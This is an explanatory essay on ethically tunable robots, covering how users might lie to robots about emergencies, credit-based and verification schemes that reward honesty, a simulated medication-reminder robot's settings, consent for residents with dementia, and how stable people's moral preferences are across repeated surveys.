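Reichert and colleagues' safeguards (a fixed list of emergencies, boarding-pass scans and sensors) catch only some lies. A boarding pass and live flight data can show that a flight leaves in twenty minutes. A camera can detect a child and roughly estimate the child's age, but it can't tell whose child it is. Sensors can't detect chronic pain, anxiety and many illnesses. A fixed list stops Bob from inventing a new kind of emergency, but he can still falsely tick one that is on the list. A doctor's letter might verify a medical claim, but it would give the robot more medical data than the tick did.

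Airports already have this problem with wheelchairs. In *Passengers are pretending to be disabled to get fast-tracked through airports* (Rogelberg, 2024), the chief executive of Frontier Airlines said he had seen 20 passengers board a flight with wheelchair assistance and only three use it to get off. The airline wanted a registration or verification system and penalties for abuse. *Able-Bodied Travelers Are Faking Disabilities to Skip Airport Lines* (Small, 2025) reports a passenger's account of a flight from Guadalajara on which 25 people boarded with wheelchairs and most walked off unaided.

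Wheelchair Travel's *“Jetway Jesus” and the Airport Wheelchair Imposters Lie* objects that many disabilities are invisible or vary from day to day. Someone may need help in a mile-long terminal but not at a small airport. The author, a wheelchair user, has taken more than 1,000 flights without suspecting anyone of faking. None of these accounts establishes how common lying is, because people who walk off a plane may have needed help to reach it. Seeing Bob walk would likewise give a robot little reason to reject his claim.

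Reichert and colleagues suggest that future work treat claims the robot cannot verify as merely probable. Suppose Alice's conditions are confirmed and the robot gives Bob's two unverified ones a 70 per cent chance of being true. By Alice's grades, his claim is then worth 2 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.9, just below her 7, so a lie would fail. But if Bob really were ill and disabled, he would still lose by the same 0.1 points. Discounting claims that are hard to prove therefore disadvantages honest people with invisible conditions.

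They also suggest adjusting how far the robot trusts each user over time. To do this, the robot would need a record of who had lied before, which it can't keep if it erases everything.

### Would people lie to a robot?

Experiments suggest that the app's design matters a great deal. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Some participants reported their own rolls, and others had a machine report theirs.

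| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through a machine, with an explicit rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Through a machine, by choosing its training examples | about 50% |
| Through a machine, with a dial from accuracy to profit | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute most of this pattern to how explicitly people had to ask for dishonesty. With the dial, people could get the machine to cheat without saying how. Falsely ticking "disabled" is an explicit lie, so Reichert and colleagues' design may discourage lying better than an app that inferred a user's status from an instruction such as "get me there as fast as possible". However, the stakes in the experiment were only a few cents, and Bob may have more to gain by lying, for example if he is about to miss a flight.

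Bob is also lying to a machine, and he might hesitate to tell Alice to her face that he was disabled. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person.

### Rules that reward honesty

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (1991) showed that lying can benefit a negotiating program. The benefit depends on the task. In *The case of the lying postman*, software agents deliver letters and negotiate over the work. Hiding a letter can benefit an agent if the agents may settle by lottery, but inventing one never does if the delivery routes form a network without loops. In self-negotiation, the effects are nearly reversed, since hiding a condition normally weakens a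 user's claim and inventing one strengthens it.

Economists often use payments to encourage people to report their preferences truthfully. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by misstating what the item is worth to them. But charging users for priority would defeat the purpose of a robot meant to weigh moral claims.

*Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo, 2018) examines how much checking would be enough to replace payments. It calls a false report harmless if it could never benefit the person making it, and only the other false reports need checks. The paper's mathematics covers rules under which payments could make people report truthfully. Nobody has shown that self-negotiation is one of these rules, but the distinction between harmless and other false reports is still useful.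 Bob's silence about his age is harmless in this sense, but any extra condition could help him against some opponent. The robot would therefore need to check every condition that strengthens a claim, including the ones its sensors cannot detect.

Ceppi and colleagues also report that, in auctions where each bidder wants one particular bundle of goods, it is enough to prevent bidders from overstating the value of what they win. A service robot might similarly ask for evidence only from users whose unverified claims give them priority. Fewer people would have to prove a disability, but those who did would be the ones who needed the robot most.

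Another approach is to have people bid for priority with credits instead of money. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) gives each person an account of credits, called karma, to bid when they need a resource. Giving way now leaves them better placed later. In an example from *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024), two cars have 9 credits each. The driver in a hurry bids 6 and goes first, while the other bids 2 and saves the rest for a day when it matters. Exaggerating urgency uses up credits, so Bob would have a reason to be honest.

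Karma suits encounters that recur daily and indefinitely, such as those between staff sharing a hospital robot, better than encounters between passengers who pass through an airport twice a year. The operator would also have to keep a credit balance for each user, though not their health data or moral grades. The balance would at least record that Bob had given way before. But bidding measures how much people want something today. Someone with a permanent disability might need priority every day and run out of credits, which is hard to accept in a system built to respect moral claims.

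### Tests in simulation

Reichert and colleagues tested the framework with a simulated TIAGo, a wheeled service robot. They placed it in front of two rooms, one for each user's request, so the room it entered showed its decision. Each of the ten invented users had up to ten conditions and grades for six dispositions. All 45 possible pairs of users negotiated twice, with the roles reversed the second time, for a total of 90 cases.

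All 90 outcomes matched the researchers' answer key. As with RobEthiChor, this confirms only that the software follows its rules. Reversing the roles never changed the outcome, so the 90 cases amount to 45 different results. Every user's status was also treated as true, so the tests don't show how the robot would handle a user who lied about it.

Decisions took about 1 second with ten dispositions and one in ten conditions true, rising to between 1.4 and 1.6 seconds in most of the largest cases, which had 100 dispositions and every condition true. Starting the components for the interrupting user took about 1 second, so most of the delay comes from keeping no data between encounters. The two-robot system needed 11.5 seconds for the largest negotiations, but it ran on the robots' own small computers and sent messages over a network, while self-negotiation ran on a laptop. The comparison therefore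 doesn't measure how much time self-negotiation itself saves.

Reichert and colleagues plan to collect real profiles and find out how people feel about a robot that uses those profiles to make decisions. A person who rated urgent requests highly at home may feel differently when the robot leaves her to handle a stranger's urgent request.

### The list users choose from

Reichert and colleagues warn that the designers' choice of dispositions may leave people unable to express what they value. With six dispositions and up to ten conditions, some conditions must share a disposition or activate none. Someone who thinks a robot should finish what it has started, or that nobody should be interrupted twice, cannot express that view through the grades they give.

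The list of dispositions also affects how much a user can gain by lying. Bob gains 7 points by Alice's grades because illness and disability count separately. If the designers had combined them into one disposition for people with health problems, and grades stopped at 5, his full claim could be worth at most 7, which would only tie with Alice's, and her side would refuse. But an honest man who was both ill and disabled would lose the same points.

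A language model could decide without a list, by reading whatever it was given about each user. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) tested this by having several older OpenAI models choose which of two people should get a parcel first. In one comparison, GPT-4o tended to serve the person with the lower complaint rate first, while o1 tended to do the opposite. Filtering the personal information given to the models made waiting times fairer. A robot that adds up six grades can't take a user's history of complaints into account unless its designers put complaints on the list, where users would see them.

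## A medication-reminder robot tuned on the resident's behalf

Users of the airport and service robots are meant to grade their own dispositions. A care robot may instead get its values from someone else, because the person it looks after may be frail or confused and often did not choose the robot. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated such a robot in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*. The robot reminds an elderly resident to take her medicine, and the care home decides how much weight it gives to her freedom, her health and the risk that something will go wrong.

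Virtue ethicists judge conduct by the character behind it and hold that people learn to act well by observing good examples. This robot's character consists of three adjustable settings, and its examples come from an experienced care worker.

### The medication dilemma

The resident can snooze or acknowledge the robot's reminder. In the simulation, she snoozes it once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that she has not taken the medicine. It can report this to an off-site care worker, who can act immediately. It can also record the missed dose and reset its timer, or remind her again. Reporting favours her health over her autonomy, and recording does the opposite. Another reminder is a compromise, but it achieves no more than recording if she keeps putting the robot off.

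A care worker reviews the robot's log several times a week, so recording a missed dose also reveals it, just a few days later than reporting would. A resident who wants nobody to know therefore has no suitable option.

### Rules, scores and past cases

The robot starts with two rules. It must obey the resident's instructions, and it must report her if she acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. Both rules are flexible, unlike those of hard ethics.

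The software then scores each possible action for autonomy and wellbeing. Obeying an instruction gets 1 for autonomy, and recording a missed dose gets 0.5. The first follow-up reminder gets −0.1, the next −0.2 and so on. Reporting a missed dose gets −0.7, the same as disobeying the resident, and physically restraining her would get −1. The wellbeing score depends on how much the medicine matters and how many doses she has already missed. Ramanayake and Nallur's formula gives recording a first missed dose without reporting it about −0.5 for a painkiller, −0.8 for blood pressure medication and almost −1 for insulin, and gives reporting it about 0.5, 0.8 and almost 1.

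Recording gets a positive autonomy score on the assumption that the resident meant to skip the dose. This is a strong assumption, because she may have acknowledged the reminder and then forgotten the dose, in which case recording doesn't respect any choice she made.

The robot also uses a store of past cases. A practitioner with more than ten years' experience in care facilities judged whether the robot's actions were acceptable in various situations, and which value each judgement served. In a new situation, the software finds the three most similar cases and combines their judgements by vote, giving closer matches more weight.

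The three character settings (autonomy, wellbeing and appetite for risk) matter only when the care worker's judgements conflict with the rules. If the care worker favoured an action that breaks a rule, the robot takes it only if it does enough good for the value the care worker had in mind, does not do too much harm to the other value, and is not too risky. A higher setting for a value lowers both the good an action must do for that value and the harm it may do to it. If the care worker objected to an action that the rules allow, the robot drops it only if it is too risky or does too much harm to the value behind the objection. The risk limit rises steeply with the risk setting, so at 5 the robot accepts less than a quarter of the risk it accepts at 10.

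### One missed painkiller, two robots

Suppose the resident has missed two doses of a painkiller and now ignores a third. The rules require a report, but the care worker's judgements favour reminding her again and then recording the lapse. One robot has an autonomy setting of 8 and a wellbeing setting of 1, and another has an autonomy setting of 1 and a wellbeing setting of 8. Both tolerate risk. These settings are illustrative, and the table assumes that the care worker's judgements served autonomy.

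| Test | Score | Robot that favours autonomy | Robot that favours wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does recording do enough for autonomy? | 0.5 | Needs 0.2, so yes | Needs 0.9, so no |
| Is recording tolerable for wellbeing? | About −0.8 | Limit is −0.9, so yes | Limit is −0.2, so no |
| Is reporting tolerable for autonomy? | −0.7 | Limit is −0.2, so no | Limit is −0.9, so yes |

The simulated robot that favoured autonomy reminded the resident again and then recorded the missed dose. The one that favoured wellbeing reported her the first time she acknowledged a reminder without taking the painkiller.

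A moderate robot with a wellbeing setting of 4 could record a first missed painkiller (−0.5 against a limit of −0.6) but not a third. If its autonomy setting also rules out reporting, it can only remind the resident again. The moderate robot in the simulation got stuck this way.

### What the robots did in all six cases

Ramanayake and Nallur combined each of three levels of medical importance with either zero or two earlier missed doses. The simulated resident never took the medicine. The medicines in the table are their examples of each level.

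| Medicine | Earlier missed doses | Care worker's advice | Autonomy, very cautious | Autonomy, accepts risk | Moderate | Wellbeing, accepts risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | 0 | Record later | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then records | Reminds, then records | Reminds, then reports |
| Blood pressure | 0 | Report later | Reminds, then reports | Reminds, then reports | Reminds, then reports | Reports at once |
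| Insulin | 0 | Report at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |
| Painkiller | 2 | Record later | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then records | Keeps reminding | Reports at once |
| Blood pressure | 2 | Report at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |
| Insulin | 2 | Report at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |

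In three of the six cases, the settings made no difference because the care worker agreed with the rules. This is a useful safeguard, because a home could not stop the robot from reporting missed insulin by choosing an extreme setting. In each of the other three, the robot that favoured wellbeing reported more readily than the care worker advised.

The very cautious robot also gives weight to autonomy, but it rates recording as too risky and reporting as too intrusive, so it keeps reminding the resident. Its formula treats a seventh follow-up reminder as being as bad for autonomy as a report. Ramanayake and Nallur concede that this behaviour is not ideal, but call it predictable because it fits the robot's character.

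Two ethicists rated every robot in every case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). The only one of the 48 ratings below 3 was a 2 for the moderate robot when it kept nagging about a painkiller after two missed doses. The other criticism concerned a case in which all four robots immediately reported two missed doses of blood pressure medication. One ethicist gave the robot that favoured wellbeing a 5 but gave the two with extreme autonomy settings a 3, because the ethicist thought robots with that character should have overruled the care worker.

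So the ethicists gave identical conduct different ratings. They were asked to take each robot's character into account, so their ratings mostly measure whether a robot acted in character and do not establish that anyone should have given it that character.

Ramanayake and Nallur also point out that some reasonable wishes fit no combination of settings. For example, a resident might want the robot to report missed painkillers at once, because untreated pain keeps her in bed, but to leave her blood pressure tablets to her. A wellbeing setting high enough to make the robot report missed painkillers would also make it report missed blood pressure tablets, because the formula gives more weight to blood pressure medication.

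### Whose preferences are these?

Very little in this robot comes from the resident. The designers wrote the rules and the scores, one care worker judged the past cases, and the care home chooses the robot's character. Ramanayake and Nallur imagine one home that wants its robots to promote autonomy and another that wants them to do so only when the risk is minimal. The resident can snooze or acknowledge a reminder, and her family has no role.

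The paper's aim was to adapt robots to institutions, so two residents of the same home would get the same character, even if one wants her son to know about every missed tablet and the other would be mortified by that. The home could store separate settings for each resident, which would be closer to the Exosoul project, where users provide their own profiles, but it would still need to decide who fills in the settings.

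In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) put a similar question to 23 people connected with a Swiss nursing home: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The proposed robot would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk them there. Every group except the residents wanted it to encourage a reluctant resident before accepting a refusal, and one therapist said that staff try at least twice. But all the groups agreed that the resident's decision should take priority over the care others thought good for her.

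The agreement did not extend to safety. Some residents wanted to walk back from therapy alone. Caregivers objected that some residents cannot judge the danger and might fall or get lost, and one said that in such a case safety comes first. Zhong and Schmiedel recommend that the robot negotiate, accept the resident's decision and then notify staff. They cite earlier focus groups in which older people and their carers likewise put autonomy first except where safety was at risk.

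A missed therapy session is less serious than missed insulin, so these interviews support leaving residents alone about painkillers more clearly than about insulin. They also cast doubt on one of Ramanayake and Nallur's scores. The medication robot scores telling the staff as badly as disobeying the resident, while Zhong and Schmiedel treat it as a compromise that still respects her decision. Much depends on what the staff do next, since a nurse who asks why is very different from one who insists on the tablet. It also matters whether the resident agreed to the report. Zhong and Schmiedel want the robot to ask her before it shares health information, but the caregivers they interviewed expected to receive it anyway.

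Caregivers have good reasons to want control of the settings. Stegner and Mutlu observed and interviewed caregivers at a senior living facility in the American Midwest for *Designing for Caregiving* (2022). The caregivers knew things that weren't in any medical record, such as which blankets a resident liked and in what order. They wanted to program the robot themselves, and nearly all wanted it to follow a hierarchy of authority. Stegner and Mutlu suggest that if a diabetic resident asks for candy, the robot should check with a caregiver first. They also describe an earlier trial of a home robot in which family members wanted to set up and control the robot.

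Only seven caregivers took part in Stegner and Mutlu's study, and no residents or relatives did. Knowing how a resident likes her bed made is a weak basis for deciding how much risk she may take with her health. Caregivers also have their own interests, because they may get into trouble if a missed dose goes unreported.

Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, had 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, judge a human or robot nurse whose patient refused medication. Participants found it more acceptable for the nurse to respect the refusal, but they saw a nurse who did so as warmer, less competent and less trustworthy. A home that tuned its robots to inspire trust might therefore get robots that override residents more often than people think is right. Only 11.5 per cent of the participants said they had ever needed home care themselves.

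Other researchers want to give older people more control. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) lists being able to configure a digital agent to one's own preferences as a separate form of autonomy. In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*, You and Zhou (2026) compared a system that asked before logging a dose, one that logged it automatically but offered an undo button, and one that did everything itself. Their 53 participants rated the fully automatic version lower for autonomy, trust and dignity. The 11 older adults they interviewed wanted different things, depending partly on how concerned they were about privacy and how vulnerable they felt. This is a good argument against using one setting for a whole home.

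An undo button would also help with false alarms. Ramanayake and Nallur assume that the robot detects "with good accuracy" whether the resident has taken her medicine, but a real sensor will sometimes fail to register a tablet she has swallowed. In *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) recommend that care workers be able to adjust a robot without specialist help, and that any personalisation be easy to review, pause and reset. A home that followed this advice should record who changed a setting and why. Otherwise a night nurse could turn down the autonomy setting, and the resident would notice only that the robot had become stricter.

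### Consent when the resident has dementia

A resident diagnosed with dementia may still be able to choose her own settings, because the capacity to decide depends on the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that a person who can no longer follow a complex medical choice may still manage everyday ones well. A woman who doesn't understand a number for "risk propensity" might say clearly that she doesn't want her daughter to hear about every missed tablet. The home should ask her in everyday terms like these before concluding that she cannot decide.

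If the resident really cannot decide, a surrogate decides for her. On the orthodox legal view, the surrogate first follows any advance directive, meaning instructions she left while she had capacity. Without one, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, working out from her past values and decisions what she would have chosen. If too little is known about these, the surrogate does what is best for her. A care home that picks one character for all its robots follows none of these steps, and neither does a daughter who picks the setting she finds least worrying, although she may know better than anyone what her mother would have wanted.

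The President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, favoured appointing a trusted person over relying on written instructions, because no document can replace a decision made on the spot by someone who cares about the patient. A robot's settings have the same limitation, since somebody chose them before knowing why the resident would refuse a particular tablet on a particular morning. They are useful for deciding when the robot should fetch the trusted person, but much less suited to deciding what happens next.

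Assent is a person's agreement to something for which she cannot give valid consent. It gives the resident a say each time the robot approaches, but it does not entitle a home to install the robot or choose its values. The caregivers whom Stegner and Mutlu observed asked residents' permission even for tasks that the residents could not opt out of. Asking is considerate and keeps residents involved in their own care, but it offers little protection if the answer changes nothing. In *What helps, what hinders?*, focus groups on a robot for dementia therapy raised both voluntariness and the respectful handling of refusals. A reminder robot might respect a refusal by leaving and returning later, or by fetching a person. If the resident turns the robot away every morning, the surrogate has reason to reconsider having it there at all.

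### Earlier instructions and present refusals

Suppose a woman in the early stages of dementia tells the robot to report every missed dose. Three years later, when her dementia is severe, she pushes the tablets away and tells the robot to leave her alone. The American legal scholars Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser disagreed about how to resolve such conflicts, although they were writing about life-sustaining treatment.

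Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argues that we should respect people's choices, even ones that seem bad for them, because autonomy lets people shape a whole life according to their own values. He rejects the common explanation that people usually know their own interests best, since we also let people act against what they themselves believe to be their interests, such as smokers who would rather not smoke. On this view, someone with severe dementia has lost the ability to shape her life in this way. She still has a right to decisions that serve her best interests, but her present demands no longer have the authority of autonomous choices. Her earlier decisions keep that authority under what Dworkin calls precedent autonomy.

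Dworkin's example is a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions. If the man changes his mind at the last moment while still competent, doctors should give him the blood. But if he asks for it only because an accident has deranged him, giving it to him violates his autonomy. Dworkin accepts that his argument has harsh consequences, since it could require doctors to let a patient with dementia die while she pleads to live. He says there may be good reasons to give in to her, but that doing so would still violate her autonomy.

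Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replied that doctors should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, draws on psychological research showing that people overestimate how unhappy illness and injury will make them. Many adapt, and a patient may no longer remember the values that led her to write the instruction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dresser also argues that a surrogate can affect only the patient's present and future, so serving interests she no longer has is pointless.

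Dworkin later answered that some interests do not depend on experience. If a sailor cared about his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he has died. In the same way, a woman's wish to avoid what she saw as the indignity of dementia can still count after she has forgotten it. The best-known test case is Margo, a cheerful woman with dementia. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* presents a hypothetical in which she has refused life-prolonging treatment in advance and then catches pneumonia. Dworkin would withhold the antibiotics, while Dresser's argument favours giving them.

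Dresser's evidence that people forecast poorly is strongest against instructions that rest on a prediction. If Margo refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, her good spirits show that she was mistaken. But she may have refused because she did not want her life to end in that condition, however pleasant it felt, and her happiness does not refute that reason. Dworkin and Dresser disagree about whether such a wish can outweigh the welfare of the woman now alive, and psychological evidence cannot settle that question.

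Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between them. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, she disputes Dworkin's claim that people with dementia have lost the capacity for autonomy. Someone with moderate Alzheimer's disease may still value her family or helping others, even if she is too confused to act on these values alone. On this account, her present values have authority, and the surrogate should help her act on them. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* also rejects precedent autonomy, arguing that respecting a person's autonomy requires honouring only her present desires.

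### What this means for a reminder

In the medication case, the woman's earlier instruction favours treatment, which she now refuses, the reverse of Margo's situation. Dworkin's argument supports reporting the missed dose if her dementia is severe and she actually gave the instruction. Under Dresser's, the surrogate must consider how the report would affect her now. Both arguments support reporting if it brings a calm nurse with insulin she needs, but Dresser's supports leaving her alone if each report leads to a frightening struggle over a painkiller she can do without. The two arguments would also conflict if she had told the robot never to report her and was now missing insulin while enjoying her life.

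Dworkin's theory supports stored profiles less than it first appears to. He requires that the patient actually made a past decision with her present circumstances in mind, and he explicitly rules out inferring one from her character or habits. The care home's settings cannot meet this condition, because the resident did not choose them. An inference from Exosoul's questionnaire would fail too, because a woman who said she would leave fruit on a tree has not made a decision about insulin. Even an autonomy setting of 8 that she chose herself would hardly qualify unless somebody had explained that, with severe dementia, it could mean nobody hears about missed doses for days. For Dworkin, such records could only be evidence of her best interests.

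A resident may also miss a tablet because she forgot it. In that case her earlier and present wishes agree, and another reminder helps her do what she wants. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot cannot tell forgetting from refusing because it gives her only two replies, "snooze" and "acknowledge". A third reply, "I don't want it", would let her refuse openly. Someone with dementia might sometimes press it by mistake, so the robot would need to check, but it would no longer have to guess her intention from an untouched tablet.

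## What happens when people are asked the same moral question again

Someone who can state her moral preferences clearly may still state different ones a few days later. Memon and colleagues' airport app stores one set of grades for each setting, and Exosoul's questionnaire presents each of its thirteen situations once. Both designs depend on the user giving much the same answers on another day. Researchers at Duke University, Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere have tested whether people do this by asking the same people the same moral questions repeatedly.

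### One kidney, two patients

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 such choices, and participants could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order to make them harder to recognise. The researchers meant three of these pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. The table shows one of each from the second of their two studies.

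| | Easy pair: A | Easy pair: B | Hard pair: A | Hard pair: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 30 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight | Normal | Overweight |
| Share of all choices | 99.2% | 0.8% | 63.2% | 36.8% |

Response stability is the number of times a person gave her most frequent answer, divided by the number of times she saw the question. If she chose the same patient 8 times out of 10, her response stability is 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5, but someone who answered ten times by tossing a coin would average about 0.62, because one side usually comes up more often than the other. A score of 0.8 is therefore only about 0.18 above the average for random answers.

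Participants almost never changed their answers to the easy pairs, where average stability was at least 99 per cent. Boerstler and colleagues summarise the rate of change for controversial pairs as 10 to 18 per cent, although the averages they list for individual pairs range from about 10 to 14 per cent. Some people split their answers to a controversial pair evenly, while others always gave the same answer. Only 5 of the 52 people analysed in the second study never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

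The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but the results come only from the 19 and 52, respectively, who answered at least half the questions. Those who gave up may well have been less careful, in which case the figures understate how often people change their answers.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one of the hard pairs, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 on their usual ones. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each detail, then added up the weights to score each patient's priority. The closer the two patients' scores were, the less stable the participant's answers tended to be. This is a problem for questionnaire designers, because they learn the most about where people draw the line from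 close cases, and little from the easy ones that people answer reliably.

### Changes in how people decide

A person can change her answer without changing how she decides, for instance because two patients seem equally deserving. To check whether participants had changed how they decide, Boerstler and colleagues trained a statistical model on each participant's answers from each session to predict her choices. They then measured how often the same participant's models agreed across all possible pairs of patients.

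| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Imaginary person who always follows the same rules | 88.3% | 88.6% |

Even the imaginary person's models give different answers on more than a tenth of pairs, because one session has too few answers to recover her rules exactly. Real people's models match each other seven to nine percentage points less often than hers do. Boerstler and colleagues find it surprising that people agree with themselves only about six points more often than they agree with strangers. The true gap is probably larger, because the models used to compare different people were trained on all of their sessions, and a model trained on more answers makes fewer mistakes.

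Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, usually about two days apart. They described each patient by eight details and showed the six repeated pairs of patients twice per session. On average, participants gave an answer different from their usual one 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and they did so more often when a pair involved more trade-offs.

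They also measured model stability, which is the agreement between the models from two sessions after allowing for luck:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 85 per cent of pairs and chance would produce 50 per cent, model stability is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7. Two models that always agree score 1. Scores tended to be lower when more time had passed between sessions, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

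Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on each measure:

| | More stable models | Less stable models |
|---|---|---|
| **More stable answers** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Less stable answers** | 55 people | 153 people |

Researchers trained three kinds of software to predict people's choices. All three made more errors for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. The gap was largest, at 16 percentage points, for a neural network trained on one person's answers. It was smallest, at 5 points, for a language model trained on everyone's answers together, but that model made more mistakes about all groups.

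Some of this gap is unavoidable. If someone gives her usual answer 80 per cent of the time, no program that knows only the question can predict her answer more often than that. But random wavering would produce a steady error rate, and the error rate for the 153 unstable people generally rose with the number of questions since training. This suggests that some of them were gradually changing how they decided, or perhaps getting tired of the survey.

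### What this does to a profile

Suppose a profile depends on six hard questions, and the user has a 15 per cent chance of departing from her usual answer on each. If the departures are independent, the chance that she gives all six usual answers in a new session is 0.85⁶, or about 38 per cent.

The session that created the profile was no more reliable. Two sessions give the same answer to one question with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, so they match on all six only about 17 per cent of the time. Some people waver much more than others, so matching profiles would be more common overall than this calculation implies, but much rarer among the people who waver most.

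Robots like RobEthiChor store grades rather than choices, and people also change the grades they give. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people rate six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, on a scale from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). When the same people rated the dilemmas again about a week later, 49 per cent of the ratings had changed, by nearly two points on average. Fourteen per cent had moved from one side of the scale to the other.

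A two-point change in a grade often makes no difference to what a robot does. At the airport lift, Alice's robot would still give way to Bob if any one of her grades moved by two points. Such a change matters more when the margin is narrow, as in the hospital test, where the retired teacher's robot gave way by a single point. Users are also most likely to waver when the margin is narrow, if robots' decisions resemble kidney choices in this respect.

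That resemblance is uncertain because the participants in both kidney studies were ordinary members of the public deciding about imaginary strangers, and nothing depended on their answers. The people who completed all five of Keswani and colleagues' sessions took about eight days on average. A robot's user would make smaller decisions, see the results and go on making them for years. She might settle into firm habits, which would make her answers more stable than those in the experiments. She might also have a child, fall ill or lose her faith, and then her old answers could be permanently wrong. Neither study lasted long enough to observe such changes.

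### A change of mind or a bad day

Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes in a person's moral views from arbitrary ones. Software that acts for a user should adopt the change when she thinks about a question and arrives at a new value, but it should ignore the change when she answers differently because she is tired or distracted.

Over the sessions, participants with stable answers came to rely more heavily on the detail they cared about most. They may have been saving effort, in which case their earlier, more thorough answers represent them better. Or practice may have taught them what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better. These explanations are hard to tell apart because both can produce exactly the same choices. Participants with unstable answers are just as hard to interpret, since they may not have formed a view yet or may prefer to consider every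 case afresh.

To look for genuine changes of mind, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 people back for a third week. The odds of a reversal between the second and third weeks were almost five times as high if the person had already reversed her judgement between the first and second, whereas a view changed for a reason should usually stay changed. Fewer than a fifth of reversals came from people who reported changing their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. Most of the changes therefore look like wavering, although the researchers asked only about thinking done outside the study and so missed anyone who reconsidered while answering.

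Boerstler and colleagues add that a person may be indifferent. If she considers two patients equally deserving, she can choose different ones on different days without being inconsistent. A robot that stored her latest choice as a preference would be making a mistake. It could instead record a tie and use the fallback rule, though the result would still matter to the people waiting for the lift.

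Even when a person's view has genuinely changed, it remains open which view should count. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a system's actions partly by whether the person still endorses them later, given her preferences by then. This gives authority to the later self, whereas Dworkin, writing about dementia, gave it to the earlier one. The proposal is a reasonable way to review a robot's conduct after a year, although the verdict depends on when someone asks her. It gives the robot little help at the lift, because nobody knows yet what she will think later.

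### Instructions kept for years

The best long-term evidence comes from end-of-life care, where people record their wishes long before anyone acts on them. The results conflict, and they concern people's wishes for their own treatment rather than their views about strangers.

van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, followed more than 5,000 Dutch people with advance directives for up to six years. Every 18 months, they asked those who had been through an event such as an illness or a bereavement whether it had changed their preferences. About 97 to 98 per cent said that their views were the same or had become stronger. Yet in each period, 6 to 10 per cent of the members of one of the two associations in the study altered a directive or wrote a new one.

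The researchers did not ask the original questions again, so their figures depend on people noticing when their own views change. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) gives reason to doubt that they do. Participants filled in a paper survey of their moral opinions, and the experimenters used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. Although participants had given those answers only moments earlier, 69 per cent missed at least one reversal.

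Studies that repeat the questions more times tend to find more change. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Among the higher-quality studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional round of questions.

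Wavering alone could produce that pattern. If people had a 15 per cent chance of giving an unusual answer each time, about 26 per cent would appear to change if asked twice, and 68 per cent if asked seven times. Murali and colleagues found no significant link between changes in people's answers and the length of the follow-up. That also fits wavering better than slow drift, though they had only 15 studies to compare. But some patients changed their wishes because their health, mood or understanding of their illness had changed. A patient who has just learned that her cancer is incurable, for example, has a good reason to reconsider.

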